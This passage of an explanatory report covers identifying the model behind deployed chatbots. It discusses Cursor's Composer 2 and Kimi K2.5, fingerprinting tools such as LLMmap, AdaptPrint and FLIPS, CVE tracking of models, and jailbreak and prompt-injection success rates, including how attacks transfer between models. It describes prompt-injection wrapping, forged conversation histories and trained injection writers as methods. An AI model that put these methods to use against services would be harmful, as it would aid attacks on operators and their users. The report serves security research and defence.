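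In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the eight developers about the forged-history flaw. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers, which fixed the flaw on roughly half of the affected sites. Another developer kept the flaw because some customers' setups depend on editing messages, but added a warning in the logs. The study also shows that looking up software in the CVE catalogue can miss such flaws. Two of the WordPress plugins each had more than ten entries for ordinary web vulnerabilities, yet the forged-history flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two years.

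### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In the Cursor case, by contrast, a single line of traffic identified the model. Cursor, made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Programmers install it on their computers, and it is not a public chatbot.

On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. Its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), describes the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, in this case mostly code. The phrase implies that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but the post didn't name one. Cursor had avoided the subject before. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, someone asked Cursor's head of research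 in 2025 whether the first Composer came from an open model, and he replied by talking about the training Cursor had added.

Within a day of the launch, a developer who posts as Fynn had the answer. VentureBeat reports that Fynn ran a proxy on a local computer, sent Cursor's traffic through it, and found this model identifier in a request:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

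Readers took it apart as follows:

| Part | Reading | Support |
|---|---|---|
| accounts … models | The format in which a hosting company names its customers' models | Inworld's catalogue has a name in the same format for a model hosted by Fireworks AI |
| anysphere | The customer, Cursor's parent company | Public knowledge |
| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Fireworks AI uses the same spelling, and Cursor confirmed the model |
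| rl | Reinforcement learning, training by reward | Cursor's launch post describes this step |
| 0317 | 17 March, two days before the launch | A guess from the format |
| s515 | Step 515 of the training | A guess from the format |
| fast | The faster of Composer 2's two variants | Fits the launch post, which makes that variant the default |

Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for others, uses the spelling with a "p" on its catalogue page, *Kimi K2.5*. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* explains the reference to Anysphere. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* says only that the numbers resemble a date and a training step. Identifying the model doesn't depend on either number.

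Cursor's engineers could have chosen a misleading internal name, and Fynn's advice to them was "At least rename the model ID." But other evidence soon supported what the name suggested. The head of pretraining at Moonshot, Kimi's developer, posted publicly that the two models had similar tokenizers (the components that split text into the units a model processes), and later deleted the posts. This may be why The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery, while VentureBeat credits Fynn.

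Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the link to Kimi within hours, according to VentureBeat. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base of the next model. On 20 March Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor then named K2.5 in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which says the team chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and of how efficiently the model would run.

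Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat report the figure as a share of all the computing, while The Decoder reports it as a share of pretraining. The first reading has more support. Either way, the figure measures effort, not how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi. For example, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same K2.5 model, but with 85 per cent of the computing spent on Cursor's own training.

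Fynn had summed up Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which was right about the base model but left out the continued pretraining. The identifier also indicates reinforcement learning but not continued pretraining. Cursor had described that step in its launch post, so an outsider needed both the traffic and the post to learn how the model was made.

The discovery was used to hold Cursor to account rather than to attack its product. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked the company to confirm or deny Composer 2's link to K2.5 and to explain why it hadn't displayed the name that K2.5's licence requires large commercial products to show. VentureBeat argued that business customers should know what their suppliers' products contain, partly because some of them care whether a model comes from China.

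According to Fynn, the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and the lack of a block in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon restored the block, but the post was already spreading and eventually reached 2.6 million views.

### Why a service that uses its own server reveals less

How much a visitor can see depends largely on where the browser sends the question. In the worst arrangement that Kaya and colleagues found, the browser contacts the model supplier directly, so every visitor can see the supplier's address and the access key. With the ten commercial plugins, the browser sends the question to the plugin company, which passes it to a supplier unseen by the visitor. The traffic then identifies the plugin company but not necessarily the supplier. In the third arrangement, the browser sends the question only to the website's own server, which contacts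 the supplier.

The third arrangement can reveal very little. The researchers focused on WordPress partly because its chatbot plugins are easy to recognise in a page's markup. Other website builders, such as Wix, often handle AI replies on the server inside a general chat feature, so the page looks much the same with or without a language model behind it.

A website's server can still reveal the model's supplier if it forwards everything it receives. The quota errors that identified OpenAI came from plugins in this third group. Some of the plugins that accepted forged histories also called the model from the website's own server, so hiding the supplier doesn't make the software safe.

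In a careful version of Riverton's assistant, the resident's browser sends her question and a conversation number to the council's server. The server looks up the earlier messages in its own records, adds the system prompt and the relevant leaflets, and calls Halden with a key that never leaves the server. When the reply comes back, the server sends only the text of the answer to the browser and discards the other fields. If something fails, the resident sees "Sorry, the assistant is unavailable" and the supplier's error message goes into the council's log.

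An outsider who inspected that page could still identify the widget company, and perhaps the release number of its script, because the browser has to load that script. Nothing in the page or the traffic would point to Halden or Larch. But the server still passes on the model's answers, including their characteristic wording.

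## Identifying the model from its answers

When neither the page source nor the network traffic names the model, an outsider can try to identify it from the chatbot's answers. Two models given the same question, system prompt and leaflets tend to word their replies differently, and a program can learn those differences from examples. This method, called active fingerprinting, works even if the operator has published nothing about the model. It also lets an outsider check a published statement, which may be out of date or omit something, as Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did.

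### Asking the chatbot what it is

The simplest approach is to ask. Pasquini and colleagues tried this while building LLMmap, their identification tool, and found that only a few of the models they tested could give their own name or maker. Most of those few were open-weight models, and they usually gave only the family. Just one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Other models named the wrong product or company. The study lists fourteen examples, including these:

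| Model | Developer | Name given in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| falcon-40b-instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| gemma-1.1-7b-it | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral |

A language model answers a question about its name as it answers any other, by producing words that are likely given its training, because it has no label to look up. Developers often train a new model partly on text from an older one, typically one of OpenAI's. If that text includes "I am ChatGPT", the new model learns that sentence too. Pasquini and colleagues consider this the usual cause of wrong names. When a Cohere model calls itself Coral, which is another Cohere product, they attribute the mistake to bias in the training data.

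The system prompt can also change the answer. If Riverton's system prompt calls the assistant "River", a resident who asks for its name will probably get "River" and learn nothing about Larch. An operator can put a false model name in the prompt to mislead people. If the prompt correctly names Larch 3 but isn't updated when the council switches suppliers, the assistant would keep giving the old name. The assistant also searches the council's website before it replies, so it might quote the launch post, in which case its answer would not be independent evidence.

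A wrong name can still help tell models apart if the model gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini answers "GPT-4" when asked which model it is, whereas the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answer "Phi". LLMmap therefore includes questions about identity and uses the replies as clues whether or not they are true.

### Choosing the questions

Pasquini and colleagues look for questions with two properties. One is that different model versions give very different answers:

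q\* = arg max_{q ∈ Q} E_{v, v′ ∈ L} [ d( LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q) ) ]

Q is the pool of possible questions, L is the set of model versions, and d measures how far apart two answers are. E is the average over pairs of versions v and v′, and q\* is the question with the largest average distance between their answers.

The other property is that a single version gives much the same answer however the operator has set it up:

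q\* = arg min_{q ∈ Q} E_{s, s′ ∈ S} [ d( s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)) ) ]

Here the version v stays fixed while the operator's setup changes from s to s′, for example through a new system prompt. S is the set of possible setups, and the formula selects the question with the smallest average distance.

Many questions have only one of these properties. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives examples of both kinds. A request for a romantic poem lacks consistency, because the same model can write very different poems on two occasions. A simple factual question about a Nobel Prize doesn't separate models, because it gets almost the same answer from every one. Riverton's question about garden waste doesn't separate them either, because any model would take the answer from the council's leaflet.

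Pasquini and colleagues found that the most useful questions ask about the model itself, make requests that its safety training leads it to refuse, raise disputed moral and scientific subjects, or contain malformed text, such as a message that switches between languages. Refusals help identify a model because developers train models to refuse such requests regardless of the operator's instructions, and the wording differs from model to model. Wrapping one question in prompt injection text, so that the model ignored the operator's instructions, raised accuracy by 4 per cent. Requests that the model would refuse anyway gained little from this.

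The researchers collected about 50 candidate questions, some handwritten and some generated by a model, and used a simple search to choose eight that worked well together. A question that distinguishes few models by itself can be worth including if it distinguishes a pair that the other questions don't.

### From eight answers to one name

LLMmap processes the answers in four steps:

1. The outsider sends the eight questions and records each one with its answer.
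2. A ready-made embedding model converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. LLMmap joins each question's list to the list for its answer and compresses the result to 384 numbers. Including the question helps when someone has reworded it.
4. A small neural network combines the eight results into one final list, which serves as the model's signature.

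In closed-set mode, LLMmap chooses from a fixed list of versions. The network's last layer converts the signature into a score for each version, and LLMmap picks the version with the highest score. The part that needs training takes up about 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

The researchers trained the network on answers from simulated chatbots whose models they knew. They ran each of the 42 versions in 75 different setups, producing 3,150 labelled sets of eight answers. The setups drew on 60 system prompts and a range of sampling settings. About a fifth also used retrieval or told the model to reason step by step.

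No system prompt or retrieval template appeared in both the training and test setups, so LLMmap couldn't score well by recognising a familiar system prompt. An outsider who tests Riverton's assistant is in a similar position, since they don't know its system prompt either.

Open-set mode does not use the fixed list. The researchers trained the network on pairs of answer sets to produce similar signatures for the same version in different setups, and dissimilar signatures for different versions. LLMmap compares an unknown chatbot's signature with those in a database and returns the closest match. Anyone can add a new model by running the eight questions on it and storing the signature, without retraining the network.

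| Test | Version in the training data? | Version in the database? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set | Yes | No database needed | 95.3% |
| Open set, version used in training | Yes | Yes | 91% |
| Open set, version left out of training | No | Yes | 81.2% |
| Detecting that a version is missing | No | No | Over 82%, for a yes-or-no answer |

For the third row, the researchers retrained the network 42 times, each time leaving out one version and adding only its signature to the database. They regard adding signatures without retraining as the normal way to use the tool, because new models keep appearing. The 81.2 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to practical performance than the 95.3 per cent.

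Closed-set accuracy reached about 90 per cent with three questions and levelled off after eight. It was at least 90 per cent for every version except Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for which it was about 85 per cent. LLMmap mostly confused that model with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which Abacus.AI made by fine-tuning it (training it further on new material).

All 42 versions date from 2024 or earlier. Only six are proprietary, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and the other 36 are open-weight. An outsider could retrain LLMmap on current models, but the published accuracy doesn't show how well it would then distinguish between similar versions, such as successive snapshots of one proprietary model. The simulated chatbots also had no filters. At Riverton, a filter might block an odd question before it reached Larch, and the outsider would then be analysing the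 filter's stock reply.

### Questions that fit the service

Li and colleagues object that a chatbot may refuse or block the questions used by LLMmap, or by any method with a fixed set of questions. A medical assistant, for example, may refuse a question about programming, and its guardrails may catch prompt injection text. Their method, AdaptPrint, has a separate language model write questions within the chatbot's own field. For Riverton, that model might write a question about which of two parking permits would suit a carer who visits at irregular hours. The reasoning needed to answer such a question is fairly settled, but the wording of the answer can vary.

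AdaptPrint then compares the chatbot's reply with those of candidate models in three ways. It gives the candidates the same question, has them continue from the chatbot's reply, and asks follow-up questions that depend on the exchange so far. It picks the candidate with the highest combined similarity as the match.

Starting from the chatbot's reply is meant to reduce the effect of the unknown system prompt. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues measured the probability that each of four small open-weight models assigned to its own answers and to the others' answers. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own.

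In a test with 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6 per cent of cases and among the top five in 92.1 per cent. An existing method used as a baseline ranked it first in about 48 per cent. Researchers who test a rival method on their own benchmark may not show it at its best. Even so, the gap suggests that these tools' accuracy depends heavily on the chatbots and system prompts in the test.

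*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) used ordinary conversations instead of test questions. One small model, Qwen-4B-Instruct, talked with chatbots on 70 topics, such as complaining about slow Wi-Fi or asking for a refund. The chatbots ran on six models under 40 system prompts, which produced 240,000 labelled conversations.

Their classifier is simpler than LLMmap's. It counts words and short runs of letters, and measures features of style such as sentence length, the frequency of each punctuation mark, and the share of long words. It identified the right model from a few turns of conversation in 98 per cent of cases. It also distinguished between two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with 95 per cent accuracy.

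This doesn't mean that chatting works better than LLMmap's questions. A random guess is right one time in six in this test and one time in 42 in LLMmap's. Four of the six models are from OpenAI, one is from Meta and one is from Alibaba, so the classifier didn't have to distinguish them from Claude or Gemini models. The training and test data were also less separate. White and colleagues used different system prompts for training and testing in another task, but they used ordinary cross-validation here, so the classifier had probably trained on conversations under the same prompts it was tested on. The study does establish that the signal is present in everyday replies. Pasquini and colleagues had found something similar with LLMmap, which was about 90 per cent accurate on answers to 30 generic requests, such as summarising a paragraph. Someone reading the council's chat records would have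 trouble telling an outsider who uses this approach from a resident.

White and colleagues couldn't measure their classifier's accuracy on public chatbots because the operators don't disclose the models. Their tests on live services measured whether a program could tell that two conversations came from the same chatbot. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random matching pair than to a random non-matching pair, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. On five airline assistants, with names and destinations disguised, the AUC was 0.867 from one pair of conversations and 0.927 from 50.

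An outsider could use matching to check whether an about page is still current. If conversations with Riverton's assistant from April and June did not match, the snapshot behind the alias might have changed, but the council might equally have rewritten the system prompt. White and colleagues trained their program on chatbots that differ only in their prompts, so it is sensitive to such edits.

### Recognising one configured instance

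Most identification methods are designed to ignore the operator's settings. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a method for detecting them. It defines an instance as a model together with its system prompt, temperature (a sampling setting) and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Its benchmark has 237 instances of 30 models.

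The method asks the model for long random sequences of two symbols. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and their mistakes differ. One might switch symbols too often, for example, while another prefers to start with the same symbol. FLIPS measures each sequence with tests that NIST, the American standards agency, published for checking random number generators, along with 25 further statistics. A classifier turns the results into a probability for each instance, and FLIPS combines the sequences by adding logarithms:

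s_k = Σ_i log p(m_k | x_i)

Here x_i stands for the measurements of the i-th sequence, and m_k for the k-th instance. The method selects the instance with the largest total. A single sequence may provide only weak evidence for the right instance, but the evidence adds up when many sequences favour the same one.

FLIPS identified the right instance in 60 per cent of cases with eight sequences, 77 per cent with 32 and 83 per cent with 64. LLMmap, which the researchers retrained for this task, reached at most 33 per cent, as expected of a tool designed to disregard an operator's settings.

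These figures correct the June 2026 version, which reported 96 per cent, as does the summary on the conference's website. In November the researchers explained that their software had filled gaps in each instance's measurements with that instance's average, calculated before they separated the training and test data. The average therefore acted as a hidden label in both sets. Without it, the original method was right in only 24.6 per cent of cases with eight sequences. The researchers then improved the method and obtained the higher figures above.

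FLIPS mostly confuses instances of the same model that have different system prompts or quantisation. It gets the underlying model wrong in roughly one case in a hundred. This seemingly better result than LLMmap's came from an easier test, because the FLIPS classifier had trained on every instance in it, including the system prompt, while LLMmap was tested on prompts that were new to it. A council assistant might also decline to write out the random symbols that FLIPS needs, since they have nothing to do with council business.

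Very short answers may be enough to check a supplier's claim. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks a model trivial questions in four languages, each answerable in one word, and records how often it gives each answer. These frequencies differ between models, though it takes many replies to see the pattern. The method is meant for checking companies that resell access to models. One company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, gave a pattern that Bruckner couldn't distinguish from an open-weight Qwen model's. An operator can therefore name the wrong model on its about page in good faith, because its supplier got the name wrong.

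### Timing and traces of the serving system

Outsiders can also measure how long a reply takes. Many chatbots display text while the model is still producing it, and a large model usually produces words more slowly than a small one on the same hardware. But speed also depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using it, so a slow answer from Riverton's assistant could mean a large model or heavy traffic. Riverton's second filter also checks the whole reply before the widget shows any of it, so outsiders can measure only the total delay, which includes retrieval and filtering.

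Timing is more useful when combined with other evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind automated attacks, cites a method that uses a website's records of visitors' actions and timings. The method distinguishes 14 models behind browsing agents, which are programs that use websites on a person's behalf. When a visitor is instead trying to identify a chatbot, speed might help to separate two versions with similar wording, such as Larch 3 and the smaller Larch 3 Mini. Speed is unlikely to identify a model by itself, because two hosts can run the same snapshot at different speeds.

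*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each hardware and software component of a system leaves small numerical traces in the text its model writes. The researchers use these traces to identify individual components, including the engine, the program that runs the model. An outsider might therefore be able to work out the versions of the surrounding software. The traces also mean that two services with the same model can produce slightly different text.

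### Combining the answers with an about page

An outsider who has read an about page doesn't need the classifier to choose among every model on the market. Bayes' rule gives the effect of combining the two:

P(v | a) = P(a | v) P(v) / Σ_u P(a | u) P(u)

P(v) is the probability that the chatbot runs version v before the test, and P(v | a) is the probability after the classifier gives answer a. P(a | v) is how often the classifier gives that answer when v is the true version. The sum is over every candidate version u.

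Suppose someone tests Riverton's assistant in December 2026 with a classifier that covers 40 versions. Four are the Larch versions still available, and the other 36 belong to other families. The classifier answers "Larch 3, third snapshot". In earlier tests it gave this answer:

- in 80 per cent of trials when the third snapshot was the true version
- in 5 per cent of trials for each of the other three Larch versions
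- in 1 per cent of trials for each of the 36 versions from other families.

With no other information, the outsider treats all 40 versions as equally likely. The equal starting probabilities cancel out, which leaves:

0.80 / (0.80 + 3 × 0.05 + 36 × 0.01) = 0.80 / 1.31 ≈ 61 per cent

An 80 per cent success rate thus gives only 61 per cent confidence, because 36 small chances of a mistake add up. If the council's page says "Larch" and the outsider trusts it completely, those 36 versions drop out:

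0.80 / (0.80 + 3 × 0.05) = 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 84 per cent

Even if the outsider gives the page only a 90 per cent chance of being right and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other families, the result is about 84 per cent.

The family name helps much less if the classifier's mistakes stay within the family. Suppose the classifier also returned "third snapshot" in 40 per cent of trials when the second snapshot was the true version. The about page would then raise the outsider's confidence from 48 per cent to only 62 per cent, because both snapshots are Larch. Some of LLMmap's errors over Llama-3-70B instead involve confusion with Smaug, which is not Meta's own model. An about page naming Meta's model would count against Smaug, but a notice reading "Built with Llama" would leave both possible.

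The same rule applies when the classifier's result contradicts the page. Suppose the page lists the model as Larch, and the outsider puts the probability that this is correct at 90 per cent. The classifier instead identifies the model as Alder 5, the only version on its list from a rival developer. It correctly identifies Alder 5 in 80 per cent of trials and mistakes any other version for it in 1 per cent. After this one test, the probability that the assistant runs on Larch is 74 per cent, and the probability that it runs on Alder 5 is 18 per cent. A second test with the same result would raise the probability of Alder 5 to about 95 per cent, provided the tests were independent.

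Repeated tests might not be independent. If an odd instruction in Riverton's system prompt makes Larch write like Alder, it will do so in every test, and repetition will only make the outsider more confident in the wrong answer. Asking different kinds of question, or using a different method, would be a better check.

### Routing, altered models and models missing from the list

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists many things that can interfere with identifying a model from its answers, including random sampling, filters, differences in system prompts, and gradual changes to the model. Most of these make the model harder to identify. Routing is a more basic problem because there may be no single model to identify.

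LLMmap treats all eight answers as coming from one version, v. If Riverton's supplier divided questions between two models, the eight answers could be a mixture, and LLMmap's training data contained no mixtures. AdaptPrint has the same weakness. Li and colleagues assume that, because operators don't upgrade often, the model stays the same during a short test. That is reasonable for upgrades, but a router can change the model between messages.

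Even if every test question reached the same model, the outsider would know only which model handles that kind of question. They could test bin-day and planning questions separately and compare the results. The classifier might still assign a resident's question to the wrong group, since only the operator knows the router's rules. Filters and query-sorting steps may use other models, whose wording never appears in a reply.

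When a model has been altered, an identification can be only partly correct. For Cursor's Composer 2, the answer "Kimi K2.5" would be right about the base model but wrong about the version. The base model is what matters to someone checking Cursor's licence, but someone studying how Composer 2 behaves would also need to know about the later training, which a classifier's answer can't show unless Composer 2 is on its list.

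Closed-set tools also fail without warning when the true version isn't on their list. Halden released Larch 4 in September 2026, so a classifier trained that summer would misidentify a Larch 4 chatbot, probably as the most similar older model. A high score wouldn't rule out this error, because it shows only that one listed version fits better than the others.

Tools can try to detect a version that is missing from their reference data, but they aren't yet reliable. When Richardeau and colleagues held back a tenth of their instances, FLIPS flagged 41 per cent of the test samples from those instances as unknown. Only 23 per cent of all the samples it flagged came from the held-back instances. Detection was hard because most of these instances differed from a known one in a single setting, and it improved when they differed in at least two.

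Pasquini and colleagues expect a missing version to be a problem only briefly after its release, until someone adds its signature to the database. That is plausible for models that anyone can download or rent. But an organisation that fine-tunes a model for its own chatbot may never give outsiders direct access to it, so they couldn't record a labelled signature. The best match in the database would then be a related model.

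## Matching a version to known weaknesses

An outsider who knows which versions a chatbot runs on still has to find out what their weaknesses are. For ordinary software, this mostly means checking a release number against a list of known vulnerabilities. Such lists rarely exist for language models, so the outsider has to rely on attack success rates from other people's tests. But the same attack on the same model can succeed much more or much less often in a different service.

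### A software flaw with a list of affected versions

React is a software library that many websites use to build their pages. One part of it, React Server Components, prepares pages on the web server. On 3 December 2025 Meta, which maintains the affected packages, published a CVE entry for a flaw in that part. The flaw, which became known as React2Shell, let anyone who could reach an affected server run their own code on it without logging in.

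GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has a copy of the entry. The entry lists three React packages, each affected in the same four releases: 19.0.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0. The flaw has a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale.

Suppose a file name on Riverton's website shows that the site runs release 19.1.1 of one of these packages. That release is on the list, so the site has the flaw. If the site ran 19.1.2, it would not have the flaw, because React fixed it in that release, among others, according to the security company Averlon. An outsider can tell the two cases apart from the version number alone, without using judgement or testing the site.

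Owners had little time to act. Tenable, another security company, reports that a working demonstration was public by 4 December. On 5 December the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and set a deadline of 12 December for action.

Even so, a matching release number doesn't settle whether an attack on a particular site would work. The entry leaves several things open:

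- **Which products contain the packages.** Meta's list gives only the packages, but Tenable names Next.js, React Router, Expo and other frameworks that include them. The makers of Next.js published a CVE number of their own, which the US National Vulnerability Database rejected as a duplicate. Someone who looked up that number alone could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to fix.
- **Whether the site uses the faulty part.** JFrog's *CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-66478 (“React2Shell”)*, a technical analysis, describes the exact conditions for an attack as unclear for sites that support Server Components but don't use the functions in which the flaw lies.
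- **Whether something in front of the site blocks the attack.** In Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182*, the hosting company announced that it had added filtering rules for every site it hosts. It also told customers not to rely on them and to upgrade at once.
- **Whether the fixed release is safe.** Averlon notes that the December fixes dealt with this flaw only. On 11 December React disclosed further flaws, which required another upgrade.

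Matching a faulty component to the products that contain it is a problem for software generally. At a forum of the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers leave customers unsure whether a flaw affects them. Ray Carney of Tenable added that a CVE entry establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

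### Where to look up a model's weaknesses

An outsider who wants the same information about Larch 3 has to search several kinds of document. One is the system card or technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a public competition in its section on prompt injection tests. The security company Gray Swan runs the competition with developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Contestants try to make named models take irreversible harmful actions, such as deleting data or sending money, and there were six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. These results apply to a particular model, but developers usually publish only the success rate of the attacks, without the text used in them.

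Research papers also list the model versions tested, so an outsider can search for a particular one. If nobody has tested the second snapshot of Larch 3, the search will find nothing, and the outsider learns very little from that about how safe it is.

Some companies collect findings from papers into catalogues with their own numbering. Promptfoo's *LLM Version Fingerprinting* is an entry in one of these, and it happens to describe LLMmap, the identification tool of Pasquini and colleagues. It makes an instructive comparison with the React2Shell entry:

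| | React2Shell in the CVE catalogue | LLMmap in Promptfoo's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A public number that the whole industry uses | An internal number, which the page distinguishes from a CVE |
| Affected versions | Four releases of three packages | Twelve names, then all 42 models in the study and "potentially others" |
| Severity | 10.0 out of 10 | Not rated |
| Confirmation | CISA lists it as exploited | One study, with no record of independent reproduction |
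| Remedy | Upgrade to a stated release | General measures, such as monitoring questions |

The catalogue's version names are also unreliable. One of the twelve is just "GPT-4", which covers several snapshots. Another is "Phi-3-medium-28k-instruct", apparently a typo for the 128k model that Pasquini and colleagues tested, so a search for the correct name could miss the entry.

### The argument over CVE numbers for models

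CISA sponsors the CVE programme, which MITRE runs. According to StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, the agency once proposed that AI engineers track vulnerabilities in models with something like the CVE system. StackAware called this a bad recommendation, arguing that CVE entries already create a lot of noise and that entries for AI systems would make this worse because the systems don't behave the same way every time.

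The most detailed case against assigning CVEs to models is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA treats a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. It argues that anyone proposing a CVE for a model should have to answer whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an entry would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no.

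NVIDIA's analogy is a website that passes visitors' text straight to a database. If a visitor uses this to extract private records, the database has worked as designed and the fault is in the website. NVIDIA would likewise blame a successful jailbreak on the application that failed to detect or limit hostile input. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. The poisoned file is a distinct object with a reproducible fault, so users could check whether they have it.

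The argument is persuasive about where an operator should put its defences, because Riverton can't repair Larch but can restrict what the assistant can do. But NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in who gets the blame. And a council choosing a model would still want to know that one fails a certain test far more often than another, whether or not anyone calls that a vulnerability.

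Other security companies agree that the catalogue fits AI badly but worry more about the gap this leaves. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that the CVE list, started in 1999, and its accompanying severity scale were designed for traditional threats. Zafran advises organisations to treat AI weaknesses as real even without a CVE number and to keep an internal register of them. It expects that suppliers will never patch some of them, so operators will have to limit the damage in other ways.

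The programme has not settled the matter. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose team manages vulnerability disclosure, called for AI companies to be "better represented" in it, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Her call doesn't commit anyone to assigning CVE numbers to jailbreaks. The July forum was mainly about the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI tools now find, and it produced no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

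For now, an outsider who searches the CVE catalogue for a chatbot is more likely to find flaws in the software packages around the model than in the model itself.

### The same model in a different service

Suppose the outsider finds a paper reporting that a certain jailbreak worked in 2 per cent of tests on the exact snapshot behind Riverton's assistant. The researchers probably tested the model on its own or with a short, neutral system prompt, but Riverton's assistant has the council's instructions, two filters and a collection of leaflets.

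Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much the system prompt alone can matter. They used three published methods to prepare jailbreaks against seven open-weight models with no special instructions. They then sent the same texts to the same models under five system prompts, each of which gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of the prompts concerned safety.

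One method's success rate rose from 2 to 58 per cent with a Llama 2 model, while another's fell from 54 to 2 per cent with a Llama 3.1 model. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was without one. Harmful requests with no jailbreak did not succeed under any of the prompts.

The direction of the change was hard to predict. The conscientious personality produced the 56-point rise in the Llama 2 case, but on the same model it added only 4 points to a second method and nothing to a third. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share. The starting rate was 14 per cent, and the prompts' effects ranged from a 10-point fall to a 50-point rise.

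The models are small and several generations old, so current ones may not show swings of the same size. Still, neither the council nor the attacker can tell the assistant's real level of risk from a published rate. Kaya and colleagues found a similar problem in their plugin tests, where Claude Sonnet 4 resisted an attack completely or not at all depending on how the surrounding software labelled the message.

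Filters add to the uncertainty. Riverton's first filter may detect a jailbreak that works on Larch and block it before it reaches the model. If the jailbreak gets through, the second filter may still block the reply.

The model can also change after the test. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks from a financial industry group, warns that suppliers may alter a model, its hidden instructions or the way it runs on their hardware without telling customers. Such an update can remove a known weakness or introduce a new one. An alias such as "Larch 3" stays the same through these updates, whereas ordinary software normally gets a new release number when its code changes.

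### Whether weaknesses carry over between versions

When nobody has published anything about the exact snapshot, an outsider can look at related ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public attack competition, found similar patterns of weakness in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated attacks, found that attacks that worked on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change. The researchers noticed this in passing and did not measure how often it happened.

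Studies that did measure how attacks transfer between models found that the direction matters. One of them, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), analyses another competition, in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to plant hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across the 13 models. The participants could see the full conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

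The researchers then tried successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others in 44 to 81 per cent of cases, but those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry in agents that browse websites. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

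This makes knowing the version less useful, because an attacker who doesn't know which model Riverton uses can start with attacks that worked on the most robust model available. It also suggests that old findings become less useful as a model family improves. If the third snapshot of Larch 3 is more robust than the second, attacks that worked on the second will tend not to work on the third.

An attacker may not need ready-made texts. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to write prompt injections against a particular target. Without further training, its injections also worked against models it had not been trained against, including GPT-6 Luna. The researchers wanted this partly because a tester may not know which model an application uses.

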